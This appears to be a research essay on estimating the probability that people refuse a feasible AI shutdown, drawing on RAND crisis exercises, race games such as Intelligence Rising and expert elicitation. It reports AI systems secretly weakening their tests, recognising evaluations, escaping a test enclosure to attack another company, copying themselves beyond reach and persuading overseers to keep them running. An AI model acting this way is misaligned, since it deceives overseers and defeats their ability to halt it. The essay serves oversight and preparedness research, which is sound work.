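# Estimating the probability of refusing an AI shutdown with wargames and expert elicitation

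## What counts as refusing a feasible shutdown

People can lose control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system because they cannot stop it, or because they can stop it but decide to leave it running. To estimate how likely that decision is, researchers have to study boards, ministers and engineers as much as software. They have few real cases to work from, and most of the evidence comes from crisis exercises, wargames, surveys and expert judgement.

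An invented case illustrates what the probability would measure. A software company uses an AI model to write most of its code. In March an engineer finds that the model has been weakening the tests meant to catch its errors and hiding the changes. When the operations team tested the off switch at the weekend, everything stopped within a minute. On Monday the board hears that the company would lose two large customers if it shut the model down, and votes five to two to keep it running and monitor it more closely.

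A halt is an order to stop running, training or deploying an AI system, and a shutdown is a complete halt. The halt this board considered was feasible because it would have worked if the people with authority had ordered it and their staff had carried it out. Failing to carry out a feasible halt is refusal. If the model had already copied itself to servers outside the company, it would have kept running even if the board had voted seven to nil for a shutdown. That would be inability, which calls for different remedies than refusal does.

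Delay can turn refusal into inability. Suppose a board is warned about a model and decides not to shut it down, although it could. If the model copies itself out of the company's systems at the end of March, and the board orders a shutdown in April, the order fails. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control partly by timing. A developer has lost control once its staff can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt what an AI system is doing to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. Anyone counting refusals therefore has to record when each one happened, because an analyst who looks only at the April order will classify the case as inability and miss the earlier refusal.

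### Definitions of loss of control

Official definitions of loss of control mostly concern what people are able to do. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, describes it as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (text from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

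Neither wording fits the boardroom case well. The Code covers the sabotage, since the company cannot reliably direct a model that secretly weakens its tests, but not the vote, because the directors kept the ability to shut the model down and chose not to use it. The Safety Report's phrase "extremely costly" is broader. A shutdown that would bring down a country's payment system might qualify, but the loss of two customers would not.

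Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, compared the Code with the Safety Report's earlier wording, which required "no clear path to regaining control". They found that the two differ in how severe an outcome must be and how soon it could happen. A coding agent that wiped a company's database against explicit instructions would meet the Code's definition but not the Safety Report's. The willingness of the people in charge plays little part in either text.

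Other writers come closer. The Safety Report distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, which comes from over-reliance on them, but its chapter on the subject deals with the active kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "passively ceding control" in its definition, although "passively" poorly describes a board that reads the evidence and votes. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, counts cases in which people are "unable to collectively decide to shut them off". Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) put it most plainly. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which applies an accident-analysis method from safety engineering to AI, they describe controllers who see that a system must go offline but are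 unwilling to act for economic, political or psychological reasons.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) has perhaps the most useful vocabulary. It uses "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development worldwide, and "Halt" for actually stopping it. Refusal occurs when an Off Switch exists and the danger is present, but no Halt follows.

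### The probability and its conditions

The quantity to estimate is the refusal probability:

P(refusal | decision-maker, warning, feasible halt)

The vertical bar means "given". The expression is the probability that a particular decision-maker, who has received a particular warning, does not carry out a shutdown that would have worked. Changing any of these conditions changes the probability, so the question "will humans shut it down?" has no single answer.

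The decision-maker comes first because control always belongs to someone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group can control a situation while another has lost control of it. The invented board controls its model, but the company's customers and the government do not.

The answer can depend heavily on who decides. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, citing a demonstrated way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It also contested the order, arguing that the bypass was narrow and already known and that nobody had shown any harm. Judging by its objections, Anthropic would not have withdrawn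 the models on that evidence without the order. An estimate for "Anthropic acting alone" would therefore have been very different from one for "Anthropic under a government order."

Sometimes it is hard to say who the decision-maker is. Carlucci and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks that leading developers publish and found that none named who has the authority to pause a system. They found a named role with the power to widen a deployment, but none with the power to narrow one. The companies may well have people with the authority to pause or narrow a deployment, but an outsider trying to estimate how they would behave does not know whom to ask about.

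The warning must be defined just as precisely. A decision-maker can reasonably treat one engineer's suspicion differently from a finding that three laboratories have reproduced. There is no agreed scale for warnings, and *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The warning also has to reach someone who can shut the system down. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their enclosure and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and by Perez's account OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those four days Hugging Face had the warning and OpenAI had the off switch, so the failure did not involve anyone refusing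 a shutdown.

Feasibility, the remaining condition, keeps inability out of the figure. Once a warning has arrived, the chance that a dangerous system keeps running has two parts:

P(keeps running) = P(no feasible halt) + P(feasible halt) × P(refusal | feasible halt)

If a halt is infeasible in 10% of such situations, and people refuse a feasible one 20% of the time, the system keeps running in 28% of them (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20). Two experts who answer "28%" and "20%" may therefore hold the same view, if the first is counting all of these situations and the second only those where a halt is feasible.

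Perez had two language models code about 1,400 reports of AI harm under a protocol he had fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was conceivable but didn't happen, what was missing was the legal authority to order it or the technical capacity to carry it out. Those cases are closer to inability than to refusal, so the 80% figure is not a refusal rate.

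The probability of refusal also depends on the period it covers. The probability per decision concerns a single vote or order. The probability per crisis covers every decision in an emergency, and it can be lower because a board that refuses on Monday may agree to a shutdown on Wednesday. It also depends on how many people can stop the system. If any one of four officials can halt it, it keeps running only if all four refuse, but if all four must agree to halt it, one refusal is enough. The probability over ten years also depends on the number of crises, and even a small probability per crisis accumulates when crises repeat.

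### Forms of refusal, and who can refuse

Few refusals are likely to be as tidy as a recorded vote. They can take at least four forms:

- An explicit no.
- Postponement until the halt no longer works or no longer helps. A second audit is prudent when there is time for one and a refusal when there is not, so the deadline has to be part of the description.
- A token measure, such as closing the public product while copies of the model go on working inside the company. Perez points out that, with AI agents, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.
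- Early reversal. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before anyone has removed the threat puts everything back where it was.

It takes judgement to tell some of these apart from sound management. Anthropic returned its withdrawn models to general use by July 1, less than three weeks after the order, but it first trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. A halt normally ends with a reopening after a repair, so this case would belong on the list only if Anthropic had reopened without the repair.

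Many people could refuse a shutdown. Engineers can decline to carry out an order or quietly delay it, and executives can decline to give one. Ministers may have to decide whether to override a company or, in an extreme case, cut power to a region. Cloud operators, whose computers run most large models, can keep serving a customer that a regulator wants offline. Few of these people would be breaking a rule written specifically to require a shutdown. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven.

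People who are allowed to stop a machine don't always stop it. Perez describes how a man fell and was caught at the foot of an escalator in a railway station near Boston in February 2026. He died ten days later. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee pressed it. Some riders may have seen the button and walked on, while others may never have noticed it, and only the first group refused in any useful sense. In many AI cases, it will also be unclear whether people refused a shutdown or didn't notice that they could order one.

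### Reasons to keep a system running

The most common reason for refusing is probably doubt about the warning. Evidence of AI misbehaviour often comes from tests, and the Safety Report notes that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, which makes both alarming and reassuring results harder to interpret. A director who wants to wait can usually find an expert who disagrees with the warning.

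The more an AI system is used, the more damage an outage does. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares future AI infrastructure to the power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense damage, and argues that dependence will make switching AI off steadily more damaging. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that an organisation can keep the technical ability to stop a system and still be under strong pressure to run it, because it has no workable alternative. Gruetzemacher concludes that leaders are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know the damage will be manageable. If he is right, backup systems and food reserves would lower the refusal probability even if nobody's views about AI changed. His conclusion rests on argument rather than measurement, but an exercise could test it by giving some groups a backup and others none.

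Competition is another reason to refuse a shutdown. The Safety Report says that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one, and that governments face a similar trade-off when they expect other countries to continue. This reason is much weaker when a halt binds everybody than when it binds only one company, so a scenario has to state what competitors are doing.

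Attachment and persuasion are less familiar causes of refusal. The Safety Report suggests that, as people form stronger emotional bonds with AI systems, some may want to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons, though nobody knows how common such motives are. Persuasion by the system itself may matter more as technical controls improve. Gruetzemacher builds on security research that aims to leave even a superintelligent system only attacks that have a real chance of failing or being detected, such as persuading humans. If that research succeeded, people would less often be unable to shut a system down, and more would depend on whether they chose to. A board that leaves a model running because the model has misled it still counts as refusing, since its order to shut down would have worked. Such cases are worth recording separately, because better evidence or a rule against consulting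 the system might have changed the vote.

### When refusal is right

Refusing a shutdown can be the right decision if the alarm is false or if stopping would do more harm than carrying on. Even pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders, and Gruetzemacher's most drastic measures include cutting power that life-support equipment depends on.

Halting is the better choice when p × H is larger than C, where p is the chance that the warning is true, H is the harm a halt would prevent if it is true, and C is the harm the halt itself would do. This means p must be larger than C/H. If an outage would cost $1 billion and the halt would prevent $20 billion of damage, the threshold is 5%.

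The chance p is often lower than it seems. Suppose one model in a hundred sabotages its tests, and a monitor flags 90% of the models that do and 5% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 models, it flags 90 that sabotage their tests and 495 that don't, so a flagged model has about a 15% chance of being a saboteur. That is well above the 5% threshold, so on these figures a board would be wrong to ignore the flag. If the outage cost $5 billion, the threshold would be 25%, and the board could defend refusing the shutdown.

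The sum leaves out the option of waiting a day to learn more, and it gives little guidance on how to set H. Someone who thinks human extinction is a real possibility will set H so high that almost any warning justifies a halt. The Safety Report records that some experts hold that view and others find such outcomes implausible, so two honest directors can agree on p and still vote differently. A refusal rate therefore means little unless we also know how strong the warning was. A 60% refusal rate would be alarming if the warning were nearly certain to be true, but it might reflect good judgement if the warning had a 2% chance of being true.

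### Where evidence can come from

Engineers usually estimate the risk of an accident by breaking it into steps and finding a frequency for each. Carlucci and colleagues explain that this does not yet work for loss of control because nobody has an established way to divide it into measurable steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how AI systems tend to behave are still immature. Refusal adds a human decision, for which there are also few records. Researchers therefore run wargames in which people face an imagined version of the decision, or ask experts to estimate how likely refusal is.

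A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants play officials or executives responding to an invented crisis. In the Day After AGI exercises run by RAND, a US research organisation, participants simulate a meeting of senior national security officials who must advise the president on how to respond. The organisers can hear who makes each argument for or against a halt.

A wargame also has human players and a scenario, but it adds rules, and the players' choices affect what happens next. For example, a team that postpones a halt may find two turns later that the halt no longer works. A run is one complete play of the game by one group. If organisers repeat the same scenario with enough groups, they can count how many runs end in refusal, though the count only describes what players do in a game.

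In structured expert elicitation, researchers ask a panel of experts a precisely worded question without any role-play, collect a probability from each, and combine the answers using a procedure chosen beforehand. Precise wording matters because an expert asked only "would they shut it down?" has to make assumptions about the decision-maker, the warning and the state of the off switch before answering.

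## Crisis exercises with government officials

RAND's Day After AGI series is probably the largest set of exercises about dangerous AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. RAND designed the series to find out what the US government would need in an AI crisis, not to measure how often officials refuse a shutdown, so anyone using the exercises to estimate that rate has to rely on what the organisers happened to write down.

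### How a Day After exercise works

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a session that lasts two hours and requires no preparation, so that RAND can repeat it with many kinds of people. Ten to sixteen players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a security crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Players represent the interests and duties of their post but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

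In turn 1, an expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, using invented intelligence reports and public information, and answers their questions. Players assume that politics and technology have changed little except as the briefing describes. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the United States should try to achieve, what it could do and what might follow. RAND also gives the players courses of action that their staffs have supposedly drawn up.

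In turn 2 the crisis develops, usually for the worse. The players hear a second briefing, ask more questions and discuss their options again to decide what to recommend to the president. At the end the facilitator asks them to look back at their first response. Some groups also consider what could have prevented the crisis.

A notetaker records the discussion, focusing on the central issues, the capabilities the players wish they had, and the plans ("playbooks") they want prepared in advance. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from several runs and publish an after-action report.

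RAND writes both turns in advance, so a group that orders a sweeping shutdown in turn 1 faces the same turn 2 as a group that does nothing. This makes the session a tabletop exercise rather than a wargame. Players never see the consequences of ordering or refusing a shutdown.

By October 2025 the team had completed 52 runs, each using one of nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the series at RAND. These runs totaled more than 1,400 player hours. The number of runs has since grown into the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page. Of the scenarios RAND has reported on, Robot Insurgency deals most directly with shutdown.

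### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In turn 1, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In turn 2, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

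Figures from Smith and colleagues show that the four groups were very different. The "principals" were people who had held senior decision-making posts, and the analysts came from RAND and other research organisations.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
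| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Seven of the fifty players were principals and thirty-three were analysts. The third group had no principals, and nine of its twelve players were junior analysts. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government.

In all four runs, players wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected and to cut critical infrastructure off from further attack, but doubted that the US government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether anyone could coordinate a shutdown on that scale. They asked for a way to switch off the riskiest systems and leave the rest running, and for a list of infrastructure to unplug first. Without such a list, they used the Department of Homeland Security's catalogue of critical sectors, which was less detailed than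 they wanted.

The players pointed out that private companies, some of them abroad, build and operate most of these machines, so the government would need their help at short notice. They also noted that a shutdown switch might fail if the attackers had already compromised the machine, so some proposed physical switches. Two groups that worked backwards from the crisis raised security and civil rights concerns about requiring manufacturers to fit switches to so many products.

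The players told the facilitator that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. Some steps seemed worth taking whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. In turn 2 every group wanted to counterattack, and their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

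The same players did not want to stop AI in general. In each run, at least some of them argued that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would require AI-enabled defences, and they wanted a plan for continuing AI research and development during an attack. Some players in every group would therefore probably have resisted an order to halt all advanced AI work, even with rogue agents in the power grid.

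### What the players were willing to stop

These results show that people playing officials will try to shut machines down when the machines are killing citizens. We can infer much less from them about whether officials would stop a profitable system on ambiguous evidence.

The players mostly talked about shutting down vehicles, robots and infrastructure, which the AI agents had attacked or might use. By turn 2 the agents themselves had spread around the world, and many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. We therefore can't use the scenario to estimate how often people refuse a feasible halt of a dangerous AI system, because the players were never able to halt the agents.

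The evidence in Robot Insurgency is also unusually strong. The harm has already happened, and the turn 2 briefing establishes who caused it. In the halting rule, p × H > C, p is therefore close to 1, and H includes further deaths. A decision-maker who would shut down infected drones under those conditions might, without being inconsistent, leave a coding model running when p was 15%.

The players also did not profit from the machines. They knew that a shutdown would hurt the economy, and they wanted plans that would spare residents catastrophic effects, but the harm would fall on the country as a whole. None of them had promised investors that the drones would keep flying, and none would lose an election if a factory closed.

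The request for targeted options is harder to interpret. A player who wants to shut down only the right systems, once somebody has identified them, may be planning carefully or putting off an unpleasant decision. RAND's notes don't show which, because no group had a working way to shut down only selected systems. If an exercise provided one, players who had been waiting for a better tool would use it, while reluctant players would find another reason to wait.

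In the first turn, players knew that an attack had taken place but not who was behind it. They thought a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would call for measures to stop China moving on Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They could not do all of this at once, so a committee that wrongly blamed China could skip measures that might contain an AI agent without anyone arguing against them. Anyone coding the runs for refusals would have to decide how to classify such a case, since the committee had received the warning but misread it.

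### When the government has backed the model

Players had more reason to hesitate in three later exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France and described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each exercise used the same two-turn method, with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing members of a Cabinet.

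The scenario concerned FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had publicly supported and funded its developer. Acting against the company meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee it, and accepting the political and economic damage of weakening a strategic asset. The players' position was much closer to that of a company board that could lose customers than any position in Robot Insurgency was.

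The players also had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks themselves, so they relied on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased assessments. A developer in that position can delay a halt without lying, by describing the misuse as limited and offering to look into it. Ministers without experts of their own will find it hard to disagree.

Participants spent much of the discussion debating when AI-enabled attacks stop being a routine problem for the police and security agencies and become a national crisis. Without agreed triggers, this debate took up time they could have spent responding. Such delay can amount to refusing a shutdown, because a Cabinet can run out of time even if nobody opposes a halt and everyone wants to act soon.

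In turn 2 a competitor released an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, with the same capabilities as FlowGPT and few safeguards. The government lost most of its leverage because criminals could switch to the new model. If restricting FlowGPT costs $1 billion, and the new model reduces the damage that the restriction would prevent from $20 billion to $2 billion, the threshold for acting rises from 5% to 50%. A minister who refuses in turn 2 may therefore have a good argument that was not available in turn 1, although a minister who expects such a competitor can use the argument from the start.

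The officials' proposals for protecting vulnerable systems ranged from restricting model access to simulating attacks on critical infrastructure. RAND's summary of the three exercises records no vote or final decision on restricting FlowGPT or taking it offline. The summary identifies plausible causes of refusal from exercises with serving policymakers, but it gives no refusal rate, even for these three groups.

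FlowGPT also differs from a system that has escaped control because criminals decide what it does, so officials can pursue them as well as the system. A report in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division over biological weapons. In ten exercises, 119 participants faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while states and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons. Although an AI system had generated the virus, players disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people trying to misuse them. They also felt a tension between security and progress in science and commerce. The capability they ranked highest was better biological surveillance and early warning.

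Real governments can be less hesitant than this suggests. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users and gave it about 90 minutes to comply, according to *When the models move faster than the rules*, by the law firm Spencer Fane. The same account reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat behind the order overstated.

### Which way the format is biased

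Many features of these exercises probably make players more willing to halt than real officials would be. One is light role-play, since someone playing the Treasury Secretary can recommend closing the ports without facing the consequences. The harm from the AI is imaginary too, so the lack of real consequences could in principle push players either way. The Robot Insurgency briefing probably pushed them towards halting, because it described that harm vividly, with a city and a death toll, but was so vague about the damage a shutdown would do that players asked for estimates. An organiser could correct this by giving each player a one-page account, with figures, of what a shutdown would do to their own department.

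The choice of players also affects the result. RAND picked analysts who were familiar with AI and its security implications, and it found many of its officials through their work on AI policy, their interest in it or the recommendations of other invitees. A real committee would include people who had thought very little about AI. How this difference changes the result depends on what the players already believe. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) studied a scenario about a race with China and found that players who emphasised safety risks favoured steps that might give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with China, while players who worried more about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed up American AI.

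The wish to shut down infected systems appeared in all four runs of Robot Insurgency, including the run in which every player had government experience, so using analysts in place of principals cannot have produced that result alone. It may have affected how strongly each group felt or how quickly it reached its view, but the after-action report does not compare the groups on either point.

RAND also chooses which options to put to the players. The Robot Insurgency synopsis already has the government considering a shutdown of digital systems in turn 1, so the players did not have to think of the idea themselves, as a real committee might. The facilitator draws out responses, and spending ten minutes on one option and two on another makes the first look more important. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. That is sensible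 when the aim is a useful conversation, but it means the four groups did not answer exactly the same question.

Open discussion can also hide what participants think. If a former deputy secretary speaks first and calls for a shutdown, a junior analyst who disagrees may keep quiet. The notes would then show a group in favour, even if only two or three people supported a shutdown and several others were unwilling to object. Participants could write down a recommendation before the discussion and another after it, which would take a few minutes and show how much their recommendations changed.

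Certainty about the culprit probably matters more than any of these. Somani and colleagues found no clear consensus on the best warning signs of loss of control. Detection currently depends on tests before release and monitoring by developers, with limited independent checking. A real committee might therefore have to act on a company's disputed test results, without a briefing that confirms what happened. *Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes an exercise closer to this situation, held in Washington in April 2025. Participants played US agencies and foreign governments dealing with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The teams struggled with how to verify the intelligence, how strongly to respond and how to contain the system. The institute's account does not record whether any team tried to stop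 the system.

That omission is common, and it limits the evidence more than any bias in the play. Smith and colleagues use phrases such as "participants sought", which could describe a unanimous group or a forceful minority. Their notetakers were also listening for missing capabilities, so the method is better at picking up inability than refusal. A complaint that the government had no way to shut down selected systems fitted the template better than a remark from a player who would not have shut them down even with the means to do so, although an analyst might have recorded that remark as a disagreement over a key issue. Even less is public about companies' exercises. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers are privately planning for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe.

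Some distortions work in the other direction, making a group look more reluctant to shut down an AI than the officials it represents. Players have two hours, no staff to call and little knowledge of what the government can do, so they may give up on a shutdown that a real agency could arrange. They can also leave a question open without consequences, because the session ends on time whether or not they have decided.

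The exercise also ends with the committee's recommendation to a president who isn't in the room. Suppose the committee always recommends a halt, the president accepts 70% of the time, and agencies and companies carry out 90% of the orders they receive. The halt then happens in 63% of cases, so the overall refusal probability is 37%, even though observers of the committee would see no refusals. The exercise can't measure early reversal either, because it ends before anyone has to decide when to switch the systems back on.

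### Preparedness and prediction

Girven writes that the goal of RAND's exercises is preparedness, not prediction, and most of the choices that weaken the exercises as measurements make sense for that goal. A planner who wants to know what the government lacks should choose a severe scenario, because a mild one would not reveal the gaps. Adjusting the scenario between runs improves the discussion. Smith and colleagues focused on loss of control because the possible harm was so large, though it was unclear how control might be lost, and they do not present the scenario as a forecast.

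Once the team has enough runs of a single scenario, it plans to analyse trends across them and judge which policies would work best. It may also compare different scenarios. The team has described possible new versions of Robot Insurgency. In one, players could analyse and attribute the attack quickly. In another, the government would already have invested in protecting critical infrastructure.

RAND could use these versions to study refusal if it assigned groups to them at random and recorded each group's decision. If groups with quick attribution recommended a shutdown sooner, that would suggest that doubt about the culprit had delayed the others. If groups with protected infrastructure were more willing to switch systems off, that would support Gruetzemacher's argument about manageable damage. Neither comparison requires players to behave exactly as real officials would, because the groups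 being compared would play under the same artificial conditions.

It may also be worth reviewing the existing notes to record whether each group had a feasible halt available, whether it recommended one, how many players dissented and how long the decision took. Many sessions would be excluded because no halt was feasible. For instance, if RAND had run 300 sessions spread evenly over nine scenarios, and only one scenario offered a feasible halt of an AI system, about 33 sessions would remain. That would still be far better than four, which are too few to estimate a rate precisely even when all four have the same outcome.

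## Race simulations and written scenarios

In a race to build more powerful AI, a team that stops may lose its lead to a rival. RAND's players didn't face this pressure when they wanted to switch off infected drones, because no rival stood to gain from it. Several groups have built games around the choice of whether to stop, and one has also written detailed stories about it set in the near future. This choice is closer to what a real company would face than the choices in most crisis exercises, but the outcome also depends more on the designers' assumptions.

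### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about a race between governments and companies to develop advanced AI. It grew out of a free-form exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The designers call the game a tabletop exercise, although it has the rules and consequences of a wargame.

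Eight to twelve people usually play, in four teams. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and decides how to use its research capacity. It can keep either choice secret. All teams commit before they know the others' choices, and the facilitator then works out the results, often by rolling dice. For example, a US team that tries to nationalise a company may have to pass a check representing opposition in Congress.

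Research follows a "technology tree", a chart of which discoveries make others possible. The top of the tree is radically transformative AI, the designers' term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams can also research safety, but this leaves less capacity for reaching the top first. New AI products create problems such as disinformation, which lower a global stability score if nobody deals with them.

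When a team is ready to deploy radically transformative AI, a dice roll decides whether the system is safe. Often more than one team reaches this point on the final turn. Each team rolls separately, and one unsafe system gives everyone a bad ending.

Suppose each roll has a one-in-six chance of going wrong. If two teams deploy, the chance that at least one system is unsafe is 1 − (5/6)², or about 31%. If one team holds back, the chance falls to about 17%. This nearly halves the risk, but everyone could still lose. If both systems shared a flaw, holding back would not reduce the risk at all. As in the FlowGPT exercise, a halt prevents less harm when a rival may cause it anyway, and here the team that halts also gives up its lead and lets its rival win.

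### The choice to deploy

In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to delay because of imminent safety concerns, and no team took it. This is probably the closest any of these exercises has come to producing a refusal rate, which at first sight is 100%.

The timing of the choice makes that figure hard to apply to real companies. A team that delayed on the final turn had no later turn to deploy a safer system, so it would have given up winning and gained very little within the game. A real company that delays for six months can still release its product afterwards. Players may also have wanted to see the result of the dice roll after playing all afternoon.

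Some groups stopped before reaching the final decision. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that pausing before the most advanced systems arrived often prevented a catastrophe, though they think such pauses may be less realistic. They don't report how many groups paused. If the groups most willing to stop did so early, those that reached the final decision were probably less cautious than average. For example, if ten of forty groups paused and never deployed, and the other thirty all went ahead, the refusal rate would be 100% among groups that reached the final decision but 75% among all groups.

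Whether a decision to deploy was defensible also depends on how dangerous the system seemed. A team that had funded plenty of safety research might reasonably have expected a good roll, while a team that had skipped it was risking everyone's future. The facilitators' summary doesn't separate these teams, so we can't tell from it how many of the decisions were defensible.

### Promises, agreements and slow governments

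The companies in these games spent much of their time persuading governments that safety was important, while putting most of their own research into getting ahead. Near the end, they hurriedly paid for the safety work they had missed or tried to get governments to pay for it. In one of the paper's examples, Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, then continues in secret. An estimate of the refusal probability based on these teams' public statements would have been much too low.

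Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games. When they do, the facilitator can ask each team privately whether it will comply or cheat, and cheating is harder if the teams have put effort into verification. Usually at least one team with significant research capacity cheated. A public record would miss this kind of refusal, because the team publicly accepts the halt and then secretly ignores it. Agreements that teams drafted in a hurry near the end did worst. Agreements had the best prospects when teams built trust over several turns and settled on strict verification.

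A game with different organisers and players went the same way. Nineteen leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw in September 2025 to find out whether their campaigning would work in a world with advanced AI. *AGI × Animals Wargame* reports that a pause agreement soon collapsed, China began stockpiling food, and by the last turn the world seemed close to war.

Governments in Intelligence Rising usually reacted to the problems of the last generation of AI while companies were building the next one. Some took strong action on safety early and then turned to other goals, so there is a serious possibility that a government that orders a halt one year will drop it by the next. In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying, so a company that refused to halt could still be stopped by a rival.

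### What the facilitators remember, and whom they watched

These findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game and wrote the paper with a fourth researcher, Alexander Saeri. The project encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. Saeri gave each of the three a summary of the forms from their own games. Each then listed answers to three broad questions, such as which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and the three met to group their answers.

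This is a sensible way to collect impressions, but it can't replace a record of what each team decided. The facilitators had also been comparing notes for years, so their three accounts are not independent. Their claim that no team ever delayed is probably more reliable than their claims about what happened "often" or "usually", because they would have remembered a team that gave up victory at the last moment. The 17 forms include an account of how each game ended, so somebody could check at least those games.

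The players were also unusual. In at least ten games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another fifteen, more than half were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. None of the players stopped at the final choice, although one would expect people with these backgrounds to stop more readily than the average executive.

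One explanation is that a race puts so much pressure on people that even the worried ones keep going. Another is that the players were imitating the companies they represented. A safety researcher playing Microsoft might deploy a risky system because she believes Microsoft would, even if she would never do it herself. In that case the game measures players' beliefs about companies, much like an informal survey of experts. Organisers could separate the two explanations by privately asking each player what they would have done in that position and what they think the real company would do.

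People also play some roles better than others. Most players came from Europe and North America, and they were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. The facilitators noticed that even US citizens struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one. They also reported that agreements often broke down when a simulated election replaced a Democratic president with a Republican, though players' ideas about the two parties may partly explain this.

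The designers also wrote the rules so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. They made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, to show players that it might surprise them. Real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than they had thought. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) treated the project as confirmation that runaway competition will lead to the reckless use of unsafe technology, but the game's results partly reflect its designers' assumptions.

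### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project, a research group whose best-known member is former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, runs a different race game. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an afternoon spent playing it. About a dozen people took part, with one playing the US president, another his chief of staff, and one man representing everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round simulated a few months, during which AI became more capable on a schedule fixed in advance.

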